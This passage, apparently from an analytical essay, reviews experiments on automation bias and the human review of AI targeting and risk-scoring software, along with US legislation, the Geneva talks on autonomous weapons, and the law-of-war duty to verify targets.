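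The researchers think West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI than the public, and they were more positive about its uses and less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

Cadets also sensibly considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

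But West Point selects its students, and these cadets may have tried harder because they were answering a survey for their own course in return for a small bonus. The public also did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become much more familiar. To find out whether the training works, researchers would have to test cadets when they arrive and again after the courses, or give the courses to only some of them.

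The public sample came from an earlier and much larger experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results fitted these expectations, although the distrust among the least experienced was slight.

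If the pattern holds, a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. That is a reason to be careful about brief training courses, but the experiment compared different people at one point in time rather than following them as they learned. It also included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The cadet study found no link between people's background in AI and automation bias, but this may not be a contradiction. Its statistical model tested for a steady rise or fall, and a curve that rises and then falls can easily appear flat in such a model. The study also had far fewer participants.

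Horowitz and Kahn had argued that members of the public could stand in for the military, because they saw no reason to think that soldiers would identify aircraft differently. The cadets' results are a reason to doubt this, so it is risky to apply findings about the public to trained officers, at least for errors that an officer can see.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Most people kept their first answer in the aircraft task, but Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a very different result from the two simulations of drone warfare they report in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

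Each participant saw a series of eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemies or as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children.

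The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was random. It disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
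| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people's initial answers were right about two-thirds of the time, but when the robot disagreed with them, their final answers were right less than half the time. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and became more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

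The robot's body and manner had little effect on people's decisions. A robot standing in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In the online version, people reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box, compared with 67.9% with a talking humanoid. This makes it easier to apply the results to targeting software, which has no humanlike form.

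Changing one's mind was not a foolish thing to do, given what participants believed. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time. If they disagree and their mistakes are unrelated, she should expect the robot to be right in

(0.35 × 0.80) ÷ [(0.35 × 0.80) + (0.65 × 0.20)]

of cases, or about 68%. She should switch every time. But if the robot is really right only half the time, switching will be correct in just 35% of cases. Her reasoning is fine and her estimate of the robot is wrong. Online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who rated it higher switched more often. Nobody had given them any evidence that it was good.

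The experiment doesn't show that people trust machines more than other people, because it had no human adviser for comparison. The cadet study had one, and cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with the algorithm and 6.1% with the human analyst. That gap was too small to mean much, as was the gap in the matched public sample. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary readiness to take advice. If so, replacing the software in a targeting cell with a confident analyst would not remove that part of the bias.

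### Whether the reviewer can check

Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot in about 60% of cases or more, while the cadets followed wrong advice in about one case in twelve. These numbers aren't directly comparable because Holbrook's figure covers only disagreements with the robot, while the cadets' figure includes rounds in which they had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, they gave up a correct answer about 11% of the time, still far below the 58% in Holbrook's study.

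The most likely reason is that the cadets could check the aircraft's wings and tail against the guide, while participants in the drone simulation had only a faint memory of a symbol that had disappeared. Those participants were also more likely to keep their first answer when they felt sure of it. The two studies differ in many other ways, including who took part and how the adviser behaved, so this explanation needs a direct test. An experiment could give participants from one group the same advice and let only half of them look at the evidence again.

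A targeting cell makes both kinds of decision. The artillery targeter who used Maven could check for a truck much as a cadet could check a tail, but he couldn't see whose truck it was. An Israeli officer with a name, a score and a recording of a voice had even less evidence. Participants in the drone simulation were in a similar position, except that they had seen the answer once.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that well-trained human judgement can make up for software that nobody fully understands. In one of their examples, a system flags a man as a threat, and a guard looks at the video and sees that he is unarmed. The argument works for that case, but a guard with equally good judgement could do much less if the system had flagged the man for his phone records.

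### When a score changes what people weigh

A machine's score can also change which considerations people weigh, even when they reject its answer.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports experiments in which lay people played officials deciding on government loans and the release of defendants before trial. Only some of them saw a computer's risk assessment. The assessment made people more averse to risk in the loan task, and made them respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk in the pretrial task. Both decisions are supposed to balance risk against other things, such as the good a loan would do or the harm of jailing somebody who hasn't been convicted.

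An invented loan officer shows why this effect can survive an override. Suppose she approves a loan if

*b* > *w* × *r*,

where *b* is the benefit to the family, *r* is the chance in per cent that they won't repay, and *w* is how much weight she gives to that risk. A family wants to repair a roof. She puts the benefit at 30 points and the risk at 25%. Before the office had software, her *w* was 1, so she would have compared 30 with 25 and approved.

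Now suppose a risk score appears at the top of every file. After a few months of looking at it first, she gives risk more weight, and her *w* rises to 1.5. The software estimates this family's risk at 40%. She knows the neighbourhood, thinks 40% is far too high and keeps her own estimate of 25%. But with the new weight, her 25 becomes 37.5, which is more than 30, so she refuses the loan.

The officer rejected the machine's estimate, but it still changed her decision. If the office asked whether she had followed the software, she could honestly say no. A study of override rates would also miss the effect, because the score influences all her decisions, including those where she thinks it is wrong. To detect the effect, the office would have to compare her decisions with those of officers who never see a score.

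The change might be an improvement, since perhaps she used to care too little about bad debts. But how much risk to accept in return for a repaired roof is a policy question, and an office that buys a tool to estimate risk more accurately has probably not decided to change its loan policy.

People with strong aims of their own may resist the influence of machine advice. The Virginia judges who saw risk scores continued to treat young defendants leniently, whereas Green and Chen's participants were not professional officials. But the judges could draw on a long legal tradition to decide what else to consider, and a clerk or an intelligence officer may have no such tradition.

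In the third experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The errors didn't decline, and they spread to items that were an even mix of two categories. The researchers suggest that participants had learned a new classification rule from the AI's mistakes.

In targeting, a score for membership of an armed group makes membership the main subject of the file. The score may lead an officer to think mostly about membership and less about who else is in the house or whether soldiers could arrest the target instead. This could happen even to an officer who seems demanding because he rejects one name in five for thin evidence of membership. None of the military experiments described here measured this effect, because their participants judged only whether the target was an enemy.

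### Recruiters who rejected nearly half the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in a field where they could weigh several things at once. The researchers presented the results at a 2024 conference in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), and the Centre published its report in January 2025.

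The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They trained software to predict from personal details who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done.

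About a third of the professionals had no software. Another third used "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used "generic" software that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals gave the advice little weight. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

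The biased software still changed the professionals' decisions. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women. The fair software removed this preference, while the generic software led to discrimination against women and Italians.

A small push that is always in the same direction can have this result without anybody obeying the machine. Suppose recruiters choose between equally good men and women 1,000 times. Without advice, they pick the woman 520 times. With software that always recommends the man, they change only 50 of those choices and pick the woman 470 times. They have still overruled the software 470 times, and each recruiter can point to many occasions when she did so.

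The professionals overrode the software about 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the Spanish police officers. But they were about as likely to follow the discriminatory software as the fair one, so their overrides didn't remove the bias.

People can ignore most of a machine's advice and still end up with some of its bias, which reconciles two summaries from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice, and *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

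The experiment can't show how the software had its effect. The professionals saw a grade for each applicant and a table of how important each characteristic was to the software. They may have moved their judgements towards the grades, or the table may have changed what they thought important. The grades influenced choices even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics, so at least part of the effect probably came from the grades themselves.

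The experiment was a poor substitute for a real job interview, since payments were a few euros and the applicants had only added up numbers. It also left out the influence of an employer. In later interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness.

### People who distrust the machine

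Reviewers who distrust software can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Training that only taught crews to doubt their computers could cause more such accidents.

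Distrust may also depend on what the advice is about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Many who received the robot's advice questioned whether a computer could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one in the robot group mentioned following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

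These comments are good evidence of what people think of moral advice from a robot, but weaker evidence of how much it influences them, since people can be swayed by advice and then find a reason that feels like their own. Targeting software also rarely gives explicit moral advice. It outputs a name, a label and perhaps a number, and an officer who would never ask a computer whether killing somebody is right may readily accept its classification of that person as a fighter.

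In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. They found that people were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, a pattern they call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the officials more alert to discrimination, so it is unclear which result is more typical of a government office.

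The recruiters and bankers also followed the generic software more often when its advice matched their preferences, though not necessarily because they trusted it more in those cases. If a recruiter's own preference makes her five percentage points more likely to choose a man and the software's advice adds another five, she will seem to follow the advice when it matches her preference and resist it when it doesn't, even though its influence is the same both times. The data fit this simpler explanation, because the professionals' preferences had about the same effect on their choices with the software as without it.

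Either explanation is a problem for human review in a war. A reviewer and a machine can catch each other's errors only if those errors differ. An officer who already suspects every young man in a certain district will probably find few mistakes in software that flags them too.

### What carries over to a targeting cell

No experiment can put real lives at stake. In the drone simulation, people were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests that they took even imaginary deaths seriously. The risk of killing real people might make an officer more careful still. But the participants had not lost friends and did not fear an attack, and B., the Israeli officer who had lost people on 7 October, said that the machine's coldness made the work easier. Higher stakes may therefore not always make people more sceptical of the machine's advice.

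These studies also leave out rank. Cadets who rejected the algorithm's advice didn't have to justify their decision to a superior officer, and nobody was waiting for a longer list of targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures place too much trust in software, staff who follow them will make errors even if they have no automation bias. They suggest testing this with teams. The nearest evidence so far is the recruiters' deference to their employers, which suggests that many people would follow such procedures.

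The experiments are also short. The cadets had ten rounds in a survey that took most of them about 12 minutes, while B. checked dozens of names a day for weeks. Wood and Rebera argue that judgement is a resource people can use up. Their argument is philosophical and not based on measurements, but most people who have marked a large pile of exams would agree with it.

Repetition probably also matters because a reviewer may see many correct answers before the first error. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. On a target list that is 90% accurate, a reviewer meets an average of one error in ten names, and may go through a whole morning of correct ones first. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. The experiments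 may therefore overstate how watchful reviewers would be with more accurate software.

The order of events probably has the same effect. In both the aircraft task and the drone simulation, participants gave their own answer before they received the machine's, and the aircraft task reminded them of it. An officer in a targeting cell usually sees the label first and may never form an independent view. The cadets' 8% is therefore roughly the rate at which people abandoned their own answer for a wrong one. It does not show that trained officers would catch the other 92% of the mistakes in a target list.

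The lack of feedback is the feature of these experiments that most closely matches military targeting. Holbrook's participants never found out whether they had been right, and they kept trusting a useless robot through all 12 rounds. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that without feedback they couldn't judge the software or their own performance. Officers in Gaza who approved strikes on junior suspects were in much the same position.

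The aircraft task also tested only one way of relying too much on a machine, accepting a wrong recommendation. People can also fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which the researchers say their design couldn't measure. Some of the Central Command staff who prepared the strikes on Iran reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. An officer who saw no warning beside the Minab school had no advice to accept or reject, so the cadets' good results are only weak evidence of whether they would have checked the building.

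## Why the concern is raised alongside autonomous weapons

Rules on autonomous weapons mostly cover whether an officer has to approve a strike, which is much easier to write into law than how carefully the officer must think before approving it. Critics of targeting software worry that an army can obey such rules and still leave most of the choosing to a machine.

Their argument has four steps:

1. Rules on autonomous weapons apply when a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike.
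2. A decision-support system keeps that person, so those rules don't apply to it.
3. If the person approves nearly everything, the strikes are nearly the same as those an autonomous weapon would carry out with the same classifier.
4. An army can therefore come close to autonomous targeting without falling under the rules that govern it.

The argument depends mostly on how similar the strikes would be with and without human review. Suppose a classifier picks 1,000 targets and is wrong about 100 of them. An autonomous weapon would attack all 1,000. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each file and catches five of the mistakes, the army still attacks 95 wrong targets. If the reviewer has half an hour and a recent photograph for each file, and catches 60, the army attacks 40 wrong targets. A law that banned the weapon but allowed the 20-second review would therefore prevent only five of the 100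 mistaken attacks.

### What the person still adds

The example leaves out some differences. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An officer with a target file has a name and address, though the name may be wrong, so a lawyer can ask who else lives there and a commander can postpone the attack until the street is empty.

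Wood and Rebera contrast the guard who can check a flagged man on video with an autonomous weapon that uses the same recognition software. If the weapon is out of radio range, nobody can stop a mistaken attack. They add that software may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom an army can lawfully kill, but miss a reason to spare him. A person can notice such a reason if the file or the video shows it.

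Wood and Rebera also concede that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person can intervene. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow. They give the example of high-frequency trading, where no human can react in time.

Slow review can protect people because it limits how many attacks an army can approve. Ten reviewers who spend half an hour on each file can approve at most 20 targets an hour. If they spend 20 seconds on each file, they can approve 1,800, and review hardly limits the number of attacks.

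People involved in targeting can also describe it later, and their accounts can change what an army does next, though they do little for the people already killed. Most of what outsiders know about how officers used Lavender comes from Israelis who used it and later spoke to a journalist. If the army had used an autonomous weapon instead, fewer people would have seen the individual decisions, and outsiders might have had to rely on records that the army controlled.

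Human approval does make it possible for a person to refuse a target. But a commander can remove most of that benefit by cutting the review from half an hour to 20 seconds, and nobody would call this a new weapon. Removing human approval altogether would probably draw scrutiny from lawyers and senior officials, while a commander can shorten the review with just an order. This is the best reason to discuss the two kinds of system together.

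### The mistakes people make without software

Defenders of these tools can point out that people also make targeting mistakes. Analysts put the Chinese embassy on a target list without any machine learning, and misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in the research on Afghanistan. A fair test would compare the software and its human reviewer with the people who would otherwise do the work, not with a perfect analyst.

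People have sometimes identified targets more accurately than software. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures are old, and current models are surely better at finding tanks. Nobody has published a similar comparison for identifying members of armed groups.

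Software that is more accurate than analysts can still lead to more mistakes if it finds many more targets. Suppose analysts find 50 targets and are wrong about 20% of them, which makes ten mistakes. With software they find 5,000 and are wrong about 10%, which makes 500 mistakes, 50 times as many at half the error rate. A commander could argue that without a target list the army would have shelled whole districts, or that the extra strikes shortened the war. Either could be true, but he would need evidence from that particular war.

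Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that there is a serious military case for autonomy and decision support, because an army that observes and decides faster than its enemy gains an advantage. The group still wants policymakers to pay urgent attention to the technology. An army could also use the technology to protect civilians, for example by looking for signs that families have returned to a street. An essay in Just Security argues that such uses exist but get too little money and attention, because investment favours speed and lethality.

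### The American directive

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first published it in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, and the current version dates from 25 January 2023.

Under the directive, the Pentagon must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then chooses targets itself. The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons, but certain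 kinds must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

A program that only recommends targets isn't a weapon, so it doesn't go through that review. The missile an officer fires afterwards may come under the directive, but only as a weapon. At Minab, the missiles apparently went where officers had sent them. Testing whether they hit the operator's chosen target wouldn't have revealed the mistake, which was in the record the operator used.

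"Appropriate" could be a demanding standard if someone applied it to Maven. An official would have to ask how much judgement an officer can exercise with the time and information available. But the directive's standard applies to the design of weapons, and a commander decides how long a review takes long after engineers have finished the design.

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to extend the rules. The House version of this year's defence policy bill includes a section from Representative Sara Jacobs that would make the Pentagon update the directive to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. According to Just Security, the new policy would have to set requirements for human responsibility, testing, training and record-keeping. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the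 military had used many decision-support systems to plan strikes in Iran and would now need "some kind of governance around those too".

The words "materially influence" would bring the American rule closer to the European Court of Justice's approach to credit scores, because an official would consider how the software affected a decision as well as who signed it.

The Senate version covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require these systems to let a commander or operator exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Just Security says this means being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, ensure that it is lawful, and understand the operational context. The Pentagon would have to place each system in one of two risk tiers and set a required level of human judgement for it.

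An essay in Just Security questions whether such wording is enough, because operators who approve only a program's final output, without examining its data, assumptions or earlier steps, may not have meaningful control. According to the essay, the bills also give little guidance on how much time and information an operator needs. An officer in the invented targeting cell could meet most of the Senate's definition without knowing that the man on his screen repairs phones, since he could terminate the strike with one click and might understand the operation well.

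Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 17 March. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to use lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), a press release from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, describes the bill's third prohibition as a ban on killing "without human authorization", which differs from the rule in the bill itself. A weapon that a commander sends into a defined area might satisfy the bill's wording without anyone authorising each attack, so a ban on killing without authorisation would be stricter on autonomous weapons. It would do nothing about nominal oversight, because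 an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has given authorisation but may have exercised very little judgement.

The part of the bill more relevant to classification would bar the military from using AI to profile or target people inside the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", meaning a legal reason that applies to the particular person and that an official can state. An officer who knows only that a system gave a man a score of 0.83 would struggle to state such a reason. This protection does not extend to people abroad, and Just Security notes that the bill's prohibitions do not cover most decision-support systems used to develop targets.

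The defense secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances, but would have to certify that the weapon's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. The strength of this safeguard depends on how those operators work. Suppose a program is wrong about 100 targets in 1,000, and careful analysts working on their own would be wrong about 60. The weapon fails the test. Now suppose the Pentagon instead compares it with a team that reviews the program's suggestions in a hurry and rejects 20 of them more or less at random, of which two are wrong and 18 are right. Of the 980 they approve, 98 are wrong. Their error rate is 10%, the same as the program's, so the weapon passes. The Pentagon could then cite the results of this nominal review as a reason to remove the reviewers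 altogether.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Slotkin introduced it, and Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists no later action. But its three prohibitions appear in the Senate's defence bill, where senators removed the waiver. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that another part of the defence bill, from Senator Mark Kelly, would turn Directive 3000.09 from a Pentagon policy into law.

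Congress has not finished the defence bill. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text in the short session after the elections. If they fail, the work will pass to the new Congress in January. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind much of the Senate's text, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee in that Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

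The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the House of Representatives that investigates human rights but can't pass bills, also held a hearing on the argument about nominal oversight on 16 September. Its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting and listed the erosion of meaningful human control as a concern. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

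Witnesses at a commission hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reported for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Members of both parties heard the warning, since a Democrat and a Republican co-chair the commission, but the hearing isn't evidence that the witnesses are right.

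### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and many governments want a new one for autonomous weapons.

A group of government experts prepared a text for the treaty's Review Conference, which began on 16 November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the text sets out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as the basis for negotiations. The experts agreed on these elements by consensus but left open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

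The talks cover only autonomous weapons. A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator decides on the targets and the use of force. Lavender and Maven are not either, on an ordinary reading, because an officer intervenes by approving the target.

A government could argue that a 20-second approval is too slight to count as human intervention. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it treated a credit score as a decision. The court could impose its interpretation on the parties to the case, but the 128 members of the weapons convention work by consensus, so any member that uses such targeting software could block this interpretation.

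The conference ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cited Reuters. Nearly 100 governments wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

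The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states had backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations a month earlier.

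A strict treaty on autonomous weapons may change little for decision-support systems. If governments agree on one by 2028, an army that uses software to choose targets and officers to approve them could probably carry on as before. It might even have a new reason to keep a person in the process for appearance's sake. That would still be better than having no person at all, for the reasons above, but it would not fix the problems with the officers' review.

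Adding decision support to the Geneva talks could easily make agreement harder, because many more armies already use it and few would accept a ban. The term also covers a wide range of tools, some as harmless as a searchable map. Campaigners who want a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore have a practical reason to keep the two subjects separate, even if they worry about both.

### Wider texts on military AI

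Other international bodies have taken up military AI as a whole. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. The Assembly affirmed that international law, including the law of war, applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resolution is broad enough to include decision support, but it creates no new duties and has no means of enforcement.

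The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. It hasn't asked for a similar ban on decision-support systems. It says such software should support human judgement, not replace it, and that people must make the legal assessments that precede an attack. Under this approach, an army could not equip a weapon with a program that recognises suspected fighters, but an officer could use the same program in an office. The distinction makes sense if the officer really examines the result.

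*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares autonomous weapons, which engage targets, with decision support systems, which inform a person who does. Blanchard and Bruun keep this formal distinction but find that both raise overlapping humanitarian and legal concerns, including about how people work with the machine. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* goes further and calls decision support a neglected source of military risk.

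The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its human oversight requirements will therefore apply to a European police force that scores suspects, but not to the same country's army when it uses a similar tool to choose whom to bomb.

The table compares the texts as they stood in late November 2026.

| Text | Covers autonomous weapons | Covers decision support | Status |
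|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No | In force as Pentagon policy |
| AI Guardrails Act | Yes | Only for people in the United States | In committee when last reported |
| House defence bill | Yes | Yes | Not yet law |
| Senate defence bill | Yes | Yes, for AI used in targeting | Not yet law |
| Geneva mandate | Yes | Apparently not | Instrument due by 2028, may not be binding |
| UN resolution 79/239 | Yes, if they use AI | Yes | Not binding |
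| EU AI Act | No, if exclusively military | No, if exclusively military | Military exclusion in force |

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war already applies to attacks planned with any of these systems. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires an army to treat them as one.

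The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states. The Pentagon accepts much of the substance. Its law-of-war manual, as revised in 2023, requires commanders to presume that a person or building is protected unless the available information indicates a military target.

This duty covers more people than the rules on autonomous weapons do. It applies to the people who plan an attack as well as the officer who approves it, regardless of who fires. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.80 and allows 20 seconds for each file is helping to plan the attacks that follow. An engineer who trained the model years earlier, for no particular attack, probably did not help plan them.

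Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A soldier under fire can check less than a planner with a month to prepare, and commanders don't have to interview every informant themselves. Relying on someone else's report is normal, and it is lawful if reasonable.

Relying on a machine's label isn't automatically unlawful, but the person using it has to know how reliable it is. Officers in Gaza were told that the Lavender program was 90% accurate. An officer who knows only that figure doesn't know whom the testers counted as a fighter or how close a particular man's score was to the threshold. Unless he can find these things out, he doesn't understand the number he is relying on.

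The law sets no probability above which doubt no longer matters. A 90% chance that a man is a fighter might seem enough in a firefight. Attacking him on the same odds is harder to defend if he is asleep at home and another hour of work could settle whether he is a fighter. The duty is to do what is feasible for each attack, so a high average accuracy across a long list of targets can't by itself satisfy it.

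Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who study the law of war, examine these problems in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025). They look at the whole targeting process because software can shape the choice of target long before a commander considers the attack. They warn that opaque outputs, automation bias and speed can make it harder for people to take the precautions the law requires. In a 2024 essay on the "need" for speed, they questioned the assumption that faster targeting is always better.

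Speed is the hardest part to judge. Officers who must approve 1,000 targets in a day can truthfully say they had no time to check each one, but the army chose that number. The enemy sets the deadline when a missile launcher is about to move, but a commander who wants a long list of fixed buildings by Saturday has set his own. Letting him make verification unfeasible by asking for more targets would defeat the purpose of the verification rule. A lawyer for the army might reply that surprise has military value on the first day of a war. This is a fair reason to hurry some attacks, though it applies better to air defences than to a building that has stood in the same place for a decade.

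The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike applied this duty when it found that the United States hadn't done everything feasible to verify the school's status. The mission didn't need to decide whether Maven was an autonomous weapon, because the duty doesn't depend on the tools used in targeting.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that proponents promise better compliance with the law through faster processing and fewer human errors. That could happen. For example, a program that compares old and new photographs of every building on a list would make more checks feasible, and the law would then expect more of commanders who have it. They could no longer justify skipping the comparison on the grounds that it would have taken ten analysts three days.

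Decision-support systems mostly escape the special rules on autonomy, including reviews before fielding, but the older duty to verify targets still applies, so critics who say these systems escape the rules are only partly right. Under the autonomy rules, senior officials can block a weapon before anyone uses it, whereas investigators usually wait until people have died to examine how targets were verified, and can do so only if the army gives them access to the file.

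### Who answers for an error

One worry about autonomous weapons is that nobody would be responsible for what they do. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that Congress was responding to the concern that such weapons might kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". A decision-support system always has a clear human decision-maker, whose name is on the approval, so investigators could end up blaming the person who had the least influence over the outcome.

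In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had left them little practice. They made serious mistakes, but much of the early coverage treated these as the whole explanation.

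B., the Israeli officer, was in a similar position. If an investigator asked who had approved a particular strike, the records might lead to him. But other people had trained the model, set the threshold, decided which deaths were acceptable and told officers that they didn't have to check the intelligence. He could have refused to take part, and he bears some responsibility for going ahead, but in his role he could not have made the list much more accurate.

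The military cases don't fit Elish's idea that the operator absorbs the blame perfectly, because armies have often blamed nobody. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew, and the Pentagon punished no one for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The CIA dismissed one officer over the Belgrade embassy bombing, but it also reprimanded six managers. An operator may be more likely to absorb the blame in a civilian accident, where a company and its insurers have an interest in finding a culprit. An army usually runs the investigation itself and has an interest in protecting its own people.

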